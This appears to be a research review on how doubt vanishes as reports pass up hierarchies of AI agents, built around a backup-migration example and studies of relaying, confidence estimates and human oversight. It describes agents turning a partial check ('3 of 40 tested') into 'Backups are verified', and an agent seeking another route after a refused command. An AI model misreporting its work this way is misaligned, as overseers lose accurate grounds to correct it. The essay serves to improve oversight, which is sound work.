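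Developers can also measure how well the rules work by planting faults in the agents' tasks. If the system flags all of 60 planted faults, developers can be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 5 percent of faults of that kind. The test gives little evidence about kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant. To find those, someone has to trace a random sample of the results that raised no exception back to the evidence. If 1 in 100 of these results contains a missed fault, a sample of 50 would contain none about 60 percent of the time, so the sample must be large or the checking must continue for months.

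The reply is weaker for a new or one-off task, because there are no similar results to test the rules on. The company in the example plans to move its 40 databases only once. Its overseer could still borrow a rule about partial checks from other work, but would have to think of this before the agents began.

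## How much doubt survives the hand-offs, and what preserves it

Both views assume that doubt disappears as results move up a hierarchy, but they differ on whether designers can control the loss. In 2026 several research groups measured this loss, mostly by passing text from one model to the next and checking how much doubt remained. Their experiments suggest that hedges disappear early, often at the first hand-off. The best evidence suggests that this happens because agents summarize other agents' summaries without seeing the underlying record.

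### What retelling removes

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a version of the game of telephone. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told the model to share the important parts with the next agent. Each later agent was a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the previous agent's message and the same instruction. The experiment had 100 chains of 100 hand-offs each.

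The researchers tracked 26 items in the article, including names, dates, amounts, survey results, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 survived to the end, and most of the loss came in the first 20 hand-offs. The text shrank to about 50 words. When the model wrote a final version for a human reader, it restored almost none of the lost items.

The name of the city survived in every chain. Sums of money and quantities, such as the 12,000 square feet of new library space, also lasted well. Quotations and percentages mostly vanished within a few hand-offs. About half of the hedges were gone after one hand-off. That figure is rough because the article had only two hedges, a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor's acknowledgment of concerns about other priorities. The early losses are the ones that matter for a real hierarchy, which may have three layers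 but not 100.

The numbers that survived were mostly facts about the project. The survey percentages, which measured support for it, survived much less often. If agents treat a backup check the same way, "40 databases" would survive more hand-offs than "3 tested". This is a guess based on one news article, but the backup reports in the example went wrong in the same way.

Disagreement also faded. Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts set out three views on how organizations should handle personal data. After 100 hand-offs, fewer than one of the three remained on average, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100 to 59 percent. An orchestrator that merges conflicting reports from subagents could lose the disagreement in a similar way.

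### Whether the remaining text sounds more certain

In a test by Ghafouri and Ferrara, a long chain of hand-offs moved both tentative and assertive texts toward the same moderate level of assertiveness. The ten short texts gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, in wording that ranged from very tentative ("remains speculative") to absurdly confident ("mathematical fact"). On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, they started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 hand-offs, all were around 4.4, and the gap between the most and least assertive had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The tentative texts had risen by up to 1.78 points, and the assertive ones had fallen by up to 2.60.

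These chains pulled everything toward the same moderate tone rather than steadily inflating confidence. A well-tested finding and a shaky one would therefore sound alike to an overseer.

Other work does find that models tend to raise certainty when they rewrite text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and chest X-ray reports. Another model then judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed the level of certainty in 37.5 to 64 percent of rewrites, depending on the model. For rewrites in the style of a newspaper, the figure reached 75 percent. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. One X-ray report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what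 the image showed, and the paraphrase stated that the disease was the cause.

In the medical task, repeated paraphrasing made the distortion worse. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty in 20 percent of the examples after one paraphrase and in 40 percent after five. In the scientific task, most of the change came with the first rewrite. Changing the prompt reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. The distortion increased when the models always picked their most likely next word, a common way to make output more predictable. All these figures depend on judgments that people often disagree about, although the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

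These findings can fit with Ghafouri and Ferrara's. Scientists and radiologists hedge carefully, and Belem and colleagues chose half of their X-ray sentences because they contained markers of certainty or doubt. If models shift text toward moderate confidence, cautious text will mostly become more confident. A subagent's report on a partial test is also cautious, so an overseer should expect inflated confidence in the reports where doubt matters most, even if the hierarchy also tones down some overconfident reports.

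*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) followed 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back, in 17 combinations of languages, models and types of chain. Hedges declined here too, while two kinds of wording that can make a claim sound firmer became more common: evidential markers, which indicate where information comes from, and factive markers, such as "know", which treat a claim as true. The rise in evidential markers is a little surprising, since Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains removed attributions. The difference may come from the task, because a translator is supposed to keep the whole article, while an agent told to share the important parts is free to cut. Hedges declined under both instructions, which makes that result more convincing.

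None of these experiments used an agent hierarchy. Ghafouri and Ferrara had one model relay news and other short texts, with no tools and no task to complete. A subagent told that a person will switch off the old servers based on its report might be more careful to keep a warning. But an orchestrator with a dozen reports to combine has more reason to cut than a model relaying 195 words. The exact rates of loss probably don't carry over to real systems, so they are a poor basis for predicting how many caveats will reach an overseer.

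### Why the orchestrator's own confidence doesn't help

If wording is unreliable, a designer might try to measure the orchestrator's uncertainty directly. Standard methods include checking the probabilities the model assigned to its words, running the same question several times to see whether the answers agree, and asking the model how sure it is.

*Lost in Communication* (2026) tested whether such estimates carry over from one agent to another. In its experiment, a subagent answered a question and an orchestrator relayed the reply. The researchers applied four standard estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models, which anyone can download. The tasks involved recalling facts learned in training, estimating magnitudes, or using tools. The orchestrator's measured uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the researchers held the relayed content fixed.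 They call this "vanishing uncertainty".

The backup example suggests why. An orchestrator that receives the sentence "Backups are verified" can be almost certain that it should pass the sentence on. A high confidence score then applies to the easy task of relaying it and has little to do with the restores. An overseer who saw "99 percent confident" beside the orchestrator's answer could be worse off than one who saw no number, because the figure would seem to cover the whole investigation.

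One response is to combine the uncertainties from every layer. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) represents a run as a graph, with an arrow from each output to the later outputs that used it. It then calculates the probability that each output is wrong, given the uncertainty of the earlier ones. It does this during a single run, so it doesn't need repeated attempts.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If a leaf agent's result has a 60 percent chance of being right, and the agent above it relays results correctly 99 percent of the time, the relayed result has only about a 59 percent chance of being right. Combining many results is also costly. Suppose the migration depends on 12 preconditions, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being true. The chance that all 12 hold is

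0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

Every subagent could reasonably report that its own precondition was probably fine, while the migration would have little better than a 50% chance of being ready. The calculation depends on accurate inputs, though, and Kaddour and colleagues found that agents can be badly overconfident about their own work. It also assumes that the preconditions fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the chance that all 12 hold would be higher.

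The framework, the software that runs the agents and passes messages between them, also affects what the orchestrator can know. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared three frameworks on tasks with four subagents, one of which gave risky advice. The orchestrator could see a safer answer from another subagent in 65.6 percent of tasks with OpenCode, 51.3 percent with Pi and 20.0 percent with OpenClaw, even when the framework had launched every subagent the orchestrator asked for. The test was designed to study attacks, so it doesn't measure how much doubt is lost when there is no attack.

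Some of that difference may come from the models, since the researchers didn't run the same set under each framework. Within OpenClaw, the share was 61.0 percent for GLM-5.2 and 7.0 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. Whatever the cause, a subagent can write a good warning that its orchestrator never receives. Even a warning that the orchestrator does receive may not change the outcome. In OpenCode tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available 84.0 percent of the time but decided the outcome only 25.0 percent of the time.

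### Summaries of summaries

The experiments so far show that information goes missing, but they don't separate the effect of writing a short report from the effect of writing it without the original evidence. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures the two effects separately.

Liu used 56 small text-based games, called worlds, each with hidden rules. In one, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps and must work out how the lamps indicate the right dial settings. For every world, the designer wrote a note of at most 300 characters that states all the rules. Models that received this note nearly always did well, so a good enough summary was possible within the limit.

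In one version of the experiment, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each. Each agent left its successor a note of up to 300 characters, based on its own round and the note it had received. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had typically learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

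Two more versions show why. In one, each new agent received the complete record of the earlier rounds instead of a note. In the other, each agent still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record first. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten worlds where the chain of notes hurt it most.

| What each player receives | What the writer of the note has read | Average score in later rounds (0 to 5) |
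|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The record of every round so far | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier rounds | There is no note | 4.29 |
| Its own history, as a single agent | There is no note | 4.24 |

The ordinary chain scored 2.59 points below the single agent. Letting the writer see the record recovered 1.82 of those points, or 70 percent, without making the note any longer. GPT-6 Astra recovered 82 percent. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered only 40 percent, partly because it was worse at summarizing a full record. Liu chose these worlds because the loss was large there. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points it had lost. Handing the full record to a new agent did not measurably lower this model's score, so the change of agent didn't cause the loss.

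Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has worked out. A rule that takes several rounds to discover exists at first only as scattered observations. An agent that makes one of these observations doesn't know it matters and leaves it out of its note, so the next agent can't combine it with its own observations.

The same thing could happen in the migration. One leaf agent gets a warning about text sorting when it restores a backup. Another, checking the new servers, notices that they run a different version of the database software. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but together they might mean that searches will return wrong results after the move. An agent higher up that reads only "sampled backups restore" and "servers are configured" can't connect the two.

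Conclusions usually carried over from one note to the next, and errors and omissions were seldom fixed. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89 percent of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time. A wrong statement survived 60 percent of the time, and the next writer corrected it 16 percent of the time. At those rates, once an agent has written "Backups are verified", the sentence is likely to stay.

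Telling the writer to take better notes did little. On the same ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 when its notes had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, and 1.65 under the plain instruction. When the notes could run to 1,500 characters, asking it to mark what it had verified and record what it couldn't explain lowered the score from 3.83 to 3.49. The extra length did help, raising the score from 1.65 to 3.83. Liu suggests that longer notes have room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

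This is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem by adding "state your uncertainty" to every agent's instructions. But asking for specific facts might still help. Liu's agents left things out because they hadn't understood them, whereas the leaf agent in the backup example knew that it had tested three of 40, and the count disappeared later. A required field for the count would have preserved it. Liu also measured what agents learn, rather than how they express doubt, and doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in real work.

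Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. The advice applies equally to compaction, in which software replaces an agent's earlier history with a summary so the agent can keep working. An orchestrator on a long job may go through compaction many times, and each summary usually builds on the one before.

Following the advice in a large hierarchy takes some planning. If each of 64 leaf agents left a 5,000-word record, the records would total 320,000 words, and delegation was meant to keep that material away from the orchestrator. Each agent could instead read the original reports from the lowest layer, without the logs. With a fan-out of four and a depth of three, each first-layer agent has 16 leaf agents below it. At 50 words each, their reports would total 800 words. In the backup example, the agent that wrote "Backups are verified" would then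 have seen "3 of 40".

### Scores and signals

Reading the record is one way to preserve doubt. Another is to pass it on with the result. Shi and colleagues, who introduced the term "confidence laundering", compared several ways of doing this.

Researchers had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, use web search to answer questions that required facts from more than one source. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers were spread over many groups, they labeled the model as uncertain on that question. They then tested how well a second program could identify the uncertain cases from what the model handed over.

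| What the model hands over | Ability to pick out uncertain cases |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 |
| The answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 |

Each figure is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen uncertain case above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model's internal state is the set of numbers it computes while producing its answer. Shi and colleagues argue that these numbers can keep traces of uncertainty that are missing from the finished answer.

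The written description did much better than the score, which is good news for human readers. But the comparison is a little unfair to scores in general, because the researchers derived the labels from a number, the spread of the answers. A system that passed this number along would have identified the uncertain cases perfectly, so the result only counts against the particular score they tested. The experiment also used one small model and measured whether answers varied, not whether they were wrong.

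Human overseers can't read internal-state signals, so Shi and colleagues recommend pairing them with readable summaries when people need to inspect the result. Designers also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an online service often don't provide. These signals might help one agent decide whether to check another's work, but the overseer would still need an explanation in words.

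The number that measures the spread of the answers is called semantic entropy. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

When all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If five attempts split three to two between "ready" and "not ready", H is about 0.67. If all five answers differ in meaning, H is about 1.61.

HASSUM, a system described in *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026), uses this measure while the agents are still working. Each time a subagent replies, the system samples four extra answers and calculates their entropy and semantic density, which is high when the answers are close in meaning. If the entropy is above 1.1 or the density is below 0.8, the orchestrator usually asks again, tries another subagent or consults several at once. It tries to settle the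 doubt before the overseer hears of it, as defenders of filtering recommend.

This raised accuracy from 19 to 41 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from 70 to 78 percent on StrategyQA, which poses yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. The system also became much better at refusing disguised harmful requests. But accuracy fell on two sets of questions that required combining facts from different sources, from 55 to 45 percent on one and from 68 to 54 percent on the other. The extra rounds mostly repeated the same mistaken reasoning, and they turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

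Neither measure was useful alone, and on StrategyQA, using just one gave worse results than using neither. The entropy threshold is also too high to catch a split between two answers. In that case H can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, so a subagent that alternated between two answers would pass the entropy test. The density measure might catch the split, but two answers can be close together by that measure and still contradict each other.

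A more serious limit is that both measures detect inconsistency, so they can miss a mistake that a model keeps repeating. In one test using entropy alone, a subagent repeatedly named the wrong founder of the University of Pittsburgh. Its answers agreed well enough to pass, so the system accepted the mistake. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small subagent models with GPT-5.4, the average entropy fell from 0.949 to 0.058, but the system's accuracy stayed about the same. Stronger models may give the orchestrator fewer signs of trouble without making fewer mistakes.

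HASSUM would miss the doubt in the backup example for a similar reason. If the leaf agent wrote its report five times, it would say each time that it had restored three of 40 backups, one with a warning, so the entropy would be zero. The doubt comes from the 37 backups that nobody tested, and rewriting the report adds no information about them.

### Reasons and pointers to evidence

A stated reason, such as "3 of 40 backups tested, one with a warning", fits this kind of doubt better. But the next agent can shorten or soften it like any other text. Software can prevent this by copying the reason upward unchanged, just as it could copy a count.

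Plain facts may also be safer than cautious phrasing. The hedge "The backups may need further testing" would probably last a hand-off or two, and it gives the overseer very little to act on. "3 of 40 tested" contains no hedging words but conveys more doubt. Quantities lasted much longer than hedges in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, but survey percentages disappeared quickly, so a designer shouldn't assume that any number will survive by itself.

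A pointer to evidence, such as a line number in a log, is short, and an agent has no reason to rephrase it. It also lets the reader check the claim without trusting the layers in between. But it only helps if someone follows it and understands what they find.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, built a system in which a subagent can pause mid-task and send the orchestrator a message that describes its progress and uncertainty, makes a request, and attaches the tool output that supports the request. The orchestrator can then change the subagent's goal, tools, background information or budget, and the subagent resumes where it stopped. The system raised the success rate on long tasks in research, digital assistance and software engineering by an average of 9.1 percent relative to the best competing method.

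If a leaf agent can make requests, one that had restored three backups and was running out of steps could pause and ask for a budget large enough to restore the other 37. An ordinary subagent can only report at the end, so the orchestrator finds out that the budget was too small after the work is over, if at all.

The table compares what each format would contain in the backup example.

| Format | In the backup example | Can the overseer read it? | Main weakness |
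|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "70 percent" | Yes | Doesn't give the reason for the doubt |
| Stated reason | "3 of 40 tested, one with a warning" | Yes | Later agents may rewrite it |
| Pointer to evidence | The line of the restore log with the warning | Yes, with some technical knowledge | Someone has to follow it |
| Semantic entropy | 0, because repeated reports agree | Yes, with an explanation | Misses errors and gaps common to every attempt |
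| Internal-state signal | A long list of numbers | No | Needs access to the model and a translation into words |

Software could combine the formats by using entropy to decide which results an agent should recheck, then sending the overseer a reason and a pointer for whatever remains unsettled. A score is useful for sorting a long list of results if somebody has tested it against results that later proved right or wrong.

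### The migration report, rewritten

The original report to the overseer was "The migration is ready." To rewrite it, suppose that the leaf agent took the first three backups in alphabetical order, and that the warning concerned a difference in how the two machines sort text. The leaf agent enters these details, the counts and the location of the log in fields that software copies upward unchanged. The orchestrator then writes:

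> The checks so far don't show that the migration is ready. An agent restored 3 of the 40 backups, the first three in alphabetical order. All three restores finished, but one produced a warning (line 212 of the restore log) that the test machine sorts text differently from the original server. Nobody has tested the other 37, which would take about five hours to restore.

The new report is about 75 words long, and a person could read it in 20 seconds. If all 12 preconditions needed an entry this long, the whole reply would take a little under four minutes to read. Most would need much less, because a precondition that an agent has fully checked can have a single line with its count and a pointer.

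The report's claim about the backups covers only the three that the agent restored. It also includes how the agent chose them, which the original chain of reports left out. Three backups picked at random are some evidence about the other 37, but the first three in alphabetical order may all come from the same department or server. The overseer can now decide whether a five-hour delay is worth it and send the warning to someone who understands databases.

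There is no percentage in the report, because none of the agents had a sound basis for one.

The rewrite still relies on the leaf agent for the count. The restore tool could fill in that field by counting the restores it ran. The agents would still have to explain the warning, because a counter can't.

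## Whether people notice what a report leaves out

Rewriting the migration report is worthwhile only if an overseer would have missed the problem without the rewrite and would act differently after reading it. An experienced overseer might distrust "The migration is ready" anyway, and a hurried one might approve the longer version too. Several studies test parts of this, some by having people read text that models had passed along and others by having people check a single agent's work. None put a person above several layers of agents, so applying them to a hierarchy takes some inference.

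### Readers of relayed text

After running their chains of hand-offs, Ghafouri and Ferrara surveyed about 200 people, recruited online, for each type of text. Participants read either the original or a version that had gone through 100 hand-offs and a final rewrite for a human reader.

Those who read the library article then answered four multiple-choice questions about it. Readers of the original got 81 percent right, and readers of the relayed version got 42 percent. The drop mostly reflects what the relayed article contained, not how well people read it. It included the cost of the project, which 78 percent of its readers got right, and the level of public support, which 88 percent got right. It left out the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who objected, and almost nobody got those right. On the jobs question, a careful reader would have chosen "This information was not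 provided", which counted as a wrong answer.

People sensed that something was missing. The average rating of whether the article gave them enough to form an opinion fell from 3.49 to 2.86 on a 7-point scale. But average support for the renovation was about the same in both groups.

These readers had a clue that something was missing, because the article had shrunk from 195 words to 67. They were much less likely to notice a claim that had changed. In the original, the councilman pointed out that a parks project in 2019 had gone 40 percent over budget. In the relayed version, the library project itself faced "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", and nothing in the new text showed that this forecast had begun as a critic's comparison. The same kind of error turned a test of three backups into "Backups are verified", although the error in the library article exaggerated doubt instead of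 hiding it.

Another group read two short texts about artificial sweeteners, one heavily hedged and one extremely overconfident. The table shows the readers' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Overconfident, original | Overconfident, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
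| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| The author's confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relaying makes text seem more authoritative than it deserves. A less worrying explanation is that the original texts were strange. One described sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called their effect on weight "an irrefutable fact". Almost any sensible rewrite would have seemed more credible. A fairer test would start with a careful, well-written text.

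The relayed version of the hedged text is still troubling. It began with "Recent research suggests" and stated that people typically make up the saved calories later in the day, whereas the original mentioned only "scattered observations" and called the effect speculative. Readers found the relayed version a full point more convincing, and they had no way to know that the reference to research was added during relaying.

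Readers noticed when arguments were missing, and the effects on their fairness ratings were large. Agreement that a text on data privacy presented several perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85, or 0.92 standard deviations. For a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker, agreement that it treated both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46, or 1.78 standard deviations. The relayed text about the speaker was two sentences long and named four considerations without giving an argument for any of them. Its readers were also less confident in their own opinions, though their average position hardly changed.

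People can tell a text is incomplete when it obviously lacks something they expected. But a report that says "The migration is ready" doesn't look incomplete, because it fully answers the overseer's question.

### Missing errors with the evidence at hand

The overseer of a single agent can usually inspect its work, unlike the readers in these surveys. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people use that access. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent error, which broke a requirement but passed the checks.

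The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing in the work, participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the requirements and question the agent.

Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught the error, so it was a poor guide to whether they needed to check the code again. Some participants ran only generic checks, some never tried an input that would expose the error, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. When the checks failed, people readily identified the problem.

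Much like the word "verified" in the backup example, a passing check in this experiment was accurate about what it covered, but people took it to cover more. Participants missed most of the silent errors even though they had all the evidence and a warning about the checks. An overseer who reads only the orchestrator's reply has neither the evidence nor the warning.

In the earlier cost example, checking everything was worse than approving everything when a check found only half the faults. If a check finds only 39 percent, it matters even more that people know where to look.

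Two ideas from older research on automation, automation bias and situation awareness, help explain the misses. Automation bias fits the participants who looked no further once a check passed. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on in a system and what it means. Mitchell and colleagues describe how operators lose it when they switch from doing the work to watching it. An attentive programmer can regain it by reading the code, but an overseer can't do so from the orchestrator's reply.

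### Who catches more

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing the subject seems to help more than being used to delegating.

The time people spend on a task may also affect whether they notice a silent error. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the gap must be the time it took to fix the error. But on the tasks where they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time without typing, 62 percent compared with about 43 percent, which suggests that they were reading and thinking.

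Feedback may have helped as well. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had performed. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent errors in the first round and 51 percent in the second, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

The lesson may wear off quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. This is discouraging for overseers, who may approve dozens of sound results between one failure and the next.

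The best-placed people did more than three times as well as the worst-placed, so overseers with relevant expertise, enough time and direct access to the work should catch much more than the average participant. But the advanced programmers still missed 43 percent of the silent errors, even though the tasks were short and self-contained.

### How experienced developers check agents

Professional developers have a stake in the code, unlike the laboratory participants. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of these developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews as evidence that people use shortcuts to oversee agents.

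The developers put a lot of effort into the start of a task, writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, and working out a plan with it. They rarely watched the agent as it worked. Afterwards, many treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done. One said he looks at the plan and objects if he dislikes something, but doesn't care what the agent does in between.

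In the backup example, this habit would make things worse. The plan might well have read "restore each backup to a test machine and check for errors". An overseer who had approved that plan would have good reason to think "verified" meant all 40. The report leaves out that the agent departed from the plan, which nobody can learn from the plan itself.

The developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, and skimmed the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and "they looked legit". Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed, which is reasonable as long as the two don't tend to miss the same problems.

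Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, and some developers chose sensibly when to use them. One approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because his colleagues would make decisions based on his understanding of it. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm.

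The interviews record what people say they do, but they don't measure how many errors people miss. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company as the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks. They often split the work themselves so they could test each piece separately. In a deep hierarchy, the orchestrator and its subagents do much of the splitting, so the overseer may never see pieces small enough to check.

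### Whether showing the doubt changes the decision

If people often miss what a report leaves out, the obvious remedy is to include it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies that come close to testing this, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser to complete tasks.

The researchers began by watching how people used the agent's existing display, which listed its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which affected six participants, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. The estimate was visible in the agent's record, but it was one line among many. Three of the six noticed it, and none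 of those three arrived at the right answer.

The researchers then had people judge finished answers using different kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A cited summary linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements for a correct answer, with checkmarks next to those it had met.

| Summary | Wrong answers that people judged correctly | Average time per answer |
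|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39 percent | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52 percent | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65 percent | 525 seconds |

Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so these figures are only a rough comparison. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One participant preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent could not find, and said the other summaries conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

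This looked promising, so the researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on another 12 people. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy was only 0.18 standard deviations higher, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could easily miss a moderate gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is concerning.

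One possible reason is that a list of assumptions looks complete, so a reader who sees five may suppose that there isn't a sixth. Checkmarks can mislead in a similar way. In the comparison of summaries, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's own record showed it as done, even if the agent hadn't done it. A checklist that software compiled from subagents' reports would have the same flaw. It would tick "backups verified" if a subagent reported it, even if the report was wrong.

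References to evidence carry a similar risk. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took fluent writing, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the supporting evidence displayed. A reference to line 212 of the restore log could therefore reassure an overseer who never opens the log. The rewritten migration report reduces this risk by describing the warning as well as giving the reference.

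Dhanorkar and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and coauthors (unrelated to the 1992 model of organizations) in which wording that expressed uncertainty in ordinary AI answers helped reduce overreliance. They also cite Schuff and coauthors, who caution that readers can misinterpret explanations because of their own biases or superficial features of the text.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's ratings point weakly in the same direction. Readers of the two original sweetener texts rated the hedged text's author as slightly more credible than the overconfident text's author (3.78 compared with 3.42). They were also a little less willing to use sweeteners after reading the hedged text (2.93 compared with 3.33). The researchers didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the wording of both texts was extreme. Still, the ratings suggest that a hedge can make readers more cautious without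 making the author seem less credible.

The visible failures in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had a stronger effect than any of these summaries. But participants had to get a passing result before they could hand in the work, whereas an overseer can read a sentence about untested backups and carry on. To test the effect of such a sentence directly, researchers could give some overseers "The migration is ready" and others the version with "3 of 40", then count how many in each group order the remaining restores.

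### When every report carries a warning

People may also learn to ignore hedges if they see them everywhere. In the earlier cost example, an overseer who checked only the doubtful fifth of the results had an average cost of 0.36 per result. If agents also hedge half of the confident results, which have a 1 percent chance of a fault, the overseer has to check 60 percent of everything, and the average cost rises to

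0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.68.

The chance that a hedged result is faulty has fallen from 40 percent to 14 percent. If agents hedge everything, the overseer can't use hedges to identify weak results, and checking all of them costs 1.00. If the overseer gets tired of the warnings and approves everything, the cost returns to 1.76.

This is another reason to prefer counts to cautious phrasing. An agent can write "Further testing may be advisable" under every result, regardless of what it did. If every result has a count instead, "3 of 40" stands out in a column where the other entries are "40 of 40" or "12 of 12".

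Designers can also try to depend less on the overseer's alertness. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on their ability to correct them. Requiring an agent to finish the restores before it reports would work this way, since the overseer would not have to notice that 37 were missing.

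## Approval gates and what the person is asked to approve

An overseer who approves a database migration allows the agent to run the command that moves the databases, and also accepts the conclusion that the move is safe because the backups are verified. Most approval gates display the action and leave the person to infer the conclusion.

When an agent at any depth asks to run a command, the software shows that command directly to the overseer, so no layer in between can reword it. But the reasons for running it have already passed through several reports. In the backup example, the subagent that asks to start the migration probably isn't the one that restored the backups. It has the task because an agent above it accepted that the backups were fine. Its request can state exactly which command will run on which server, but it would look the same whether the leaf agent had restored 3 backups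 or 40.

If the overseer refuses a command, the agent doesn't run it, but the sentence "Backups are verified" stays in its context, and the agent may look for another way to finish the job. If the overseer rejects that conclusion instead, the agents have to re-examine the evidence.

### How Claude Code and Codex ask for permission

Claude Code's Manual mode requires a person's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. Starting a subagent needs no approval, so the overseer doesn't get a say in how the orchestrator divides the work unless they ask for one.

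In newer versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode instead of Manual mode. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. An overseer who keeps the standard settings might therefore never see a prompt for the migration. To make sure they see one, they could add an "ask" rule for the migration command, since no mode automatically approves commands with such a rule.

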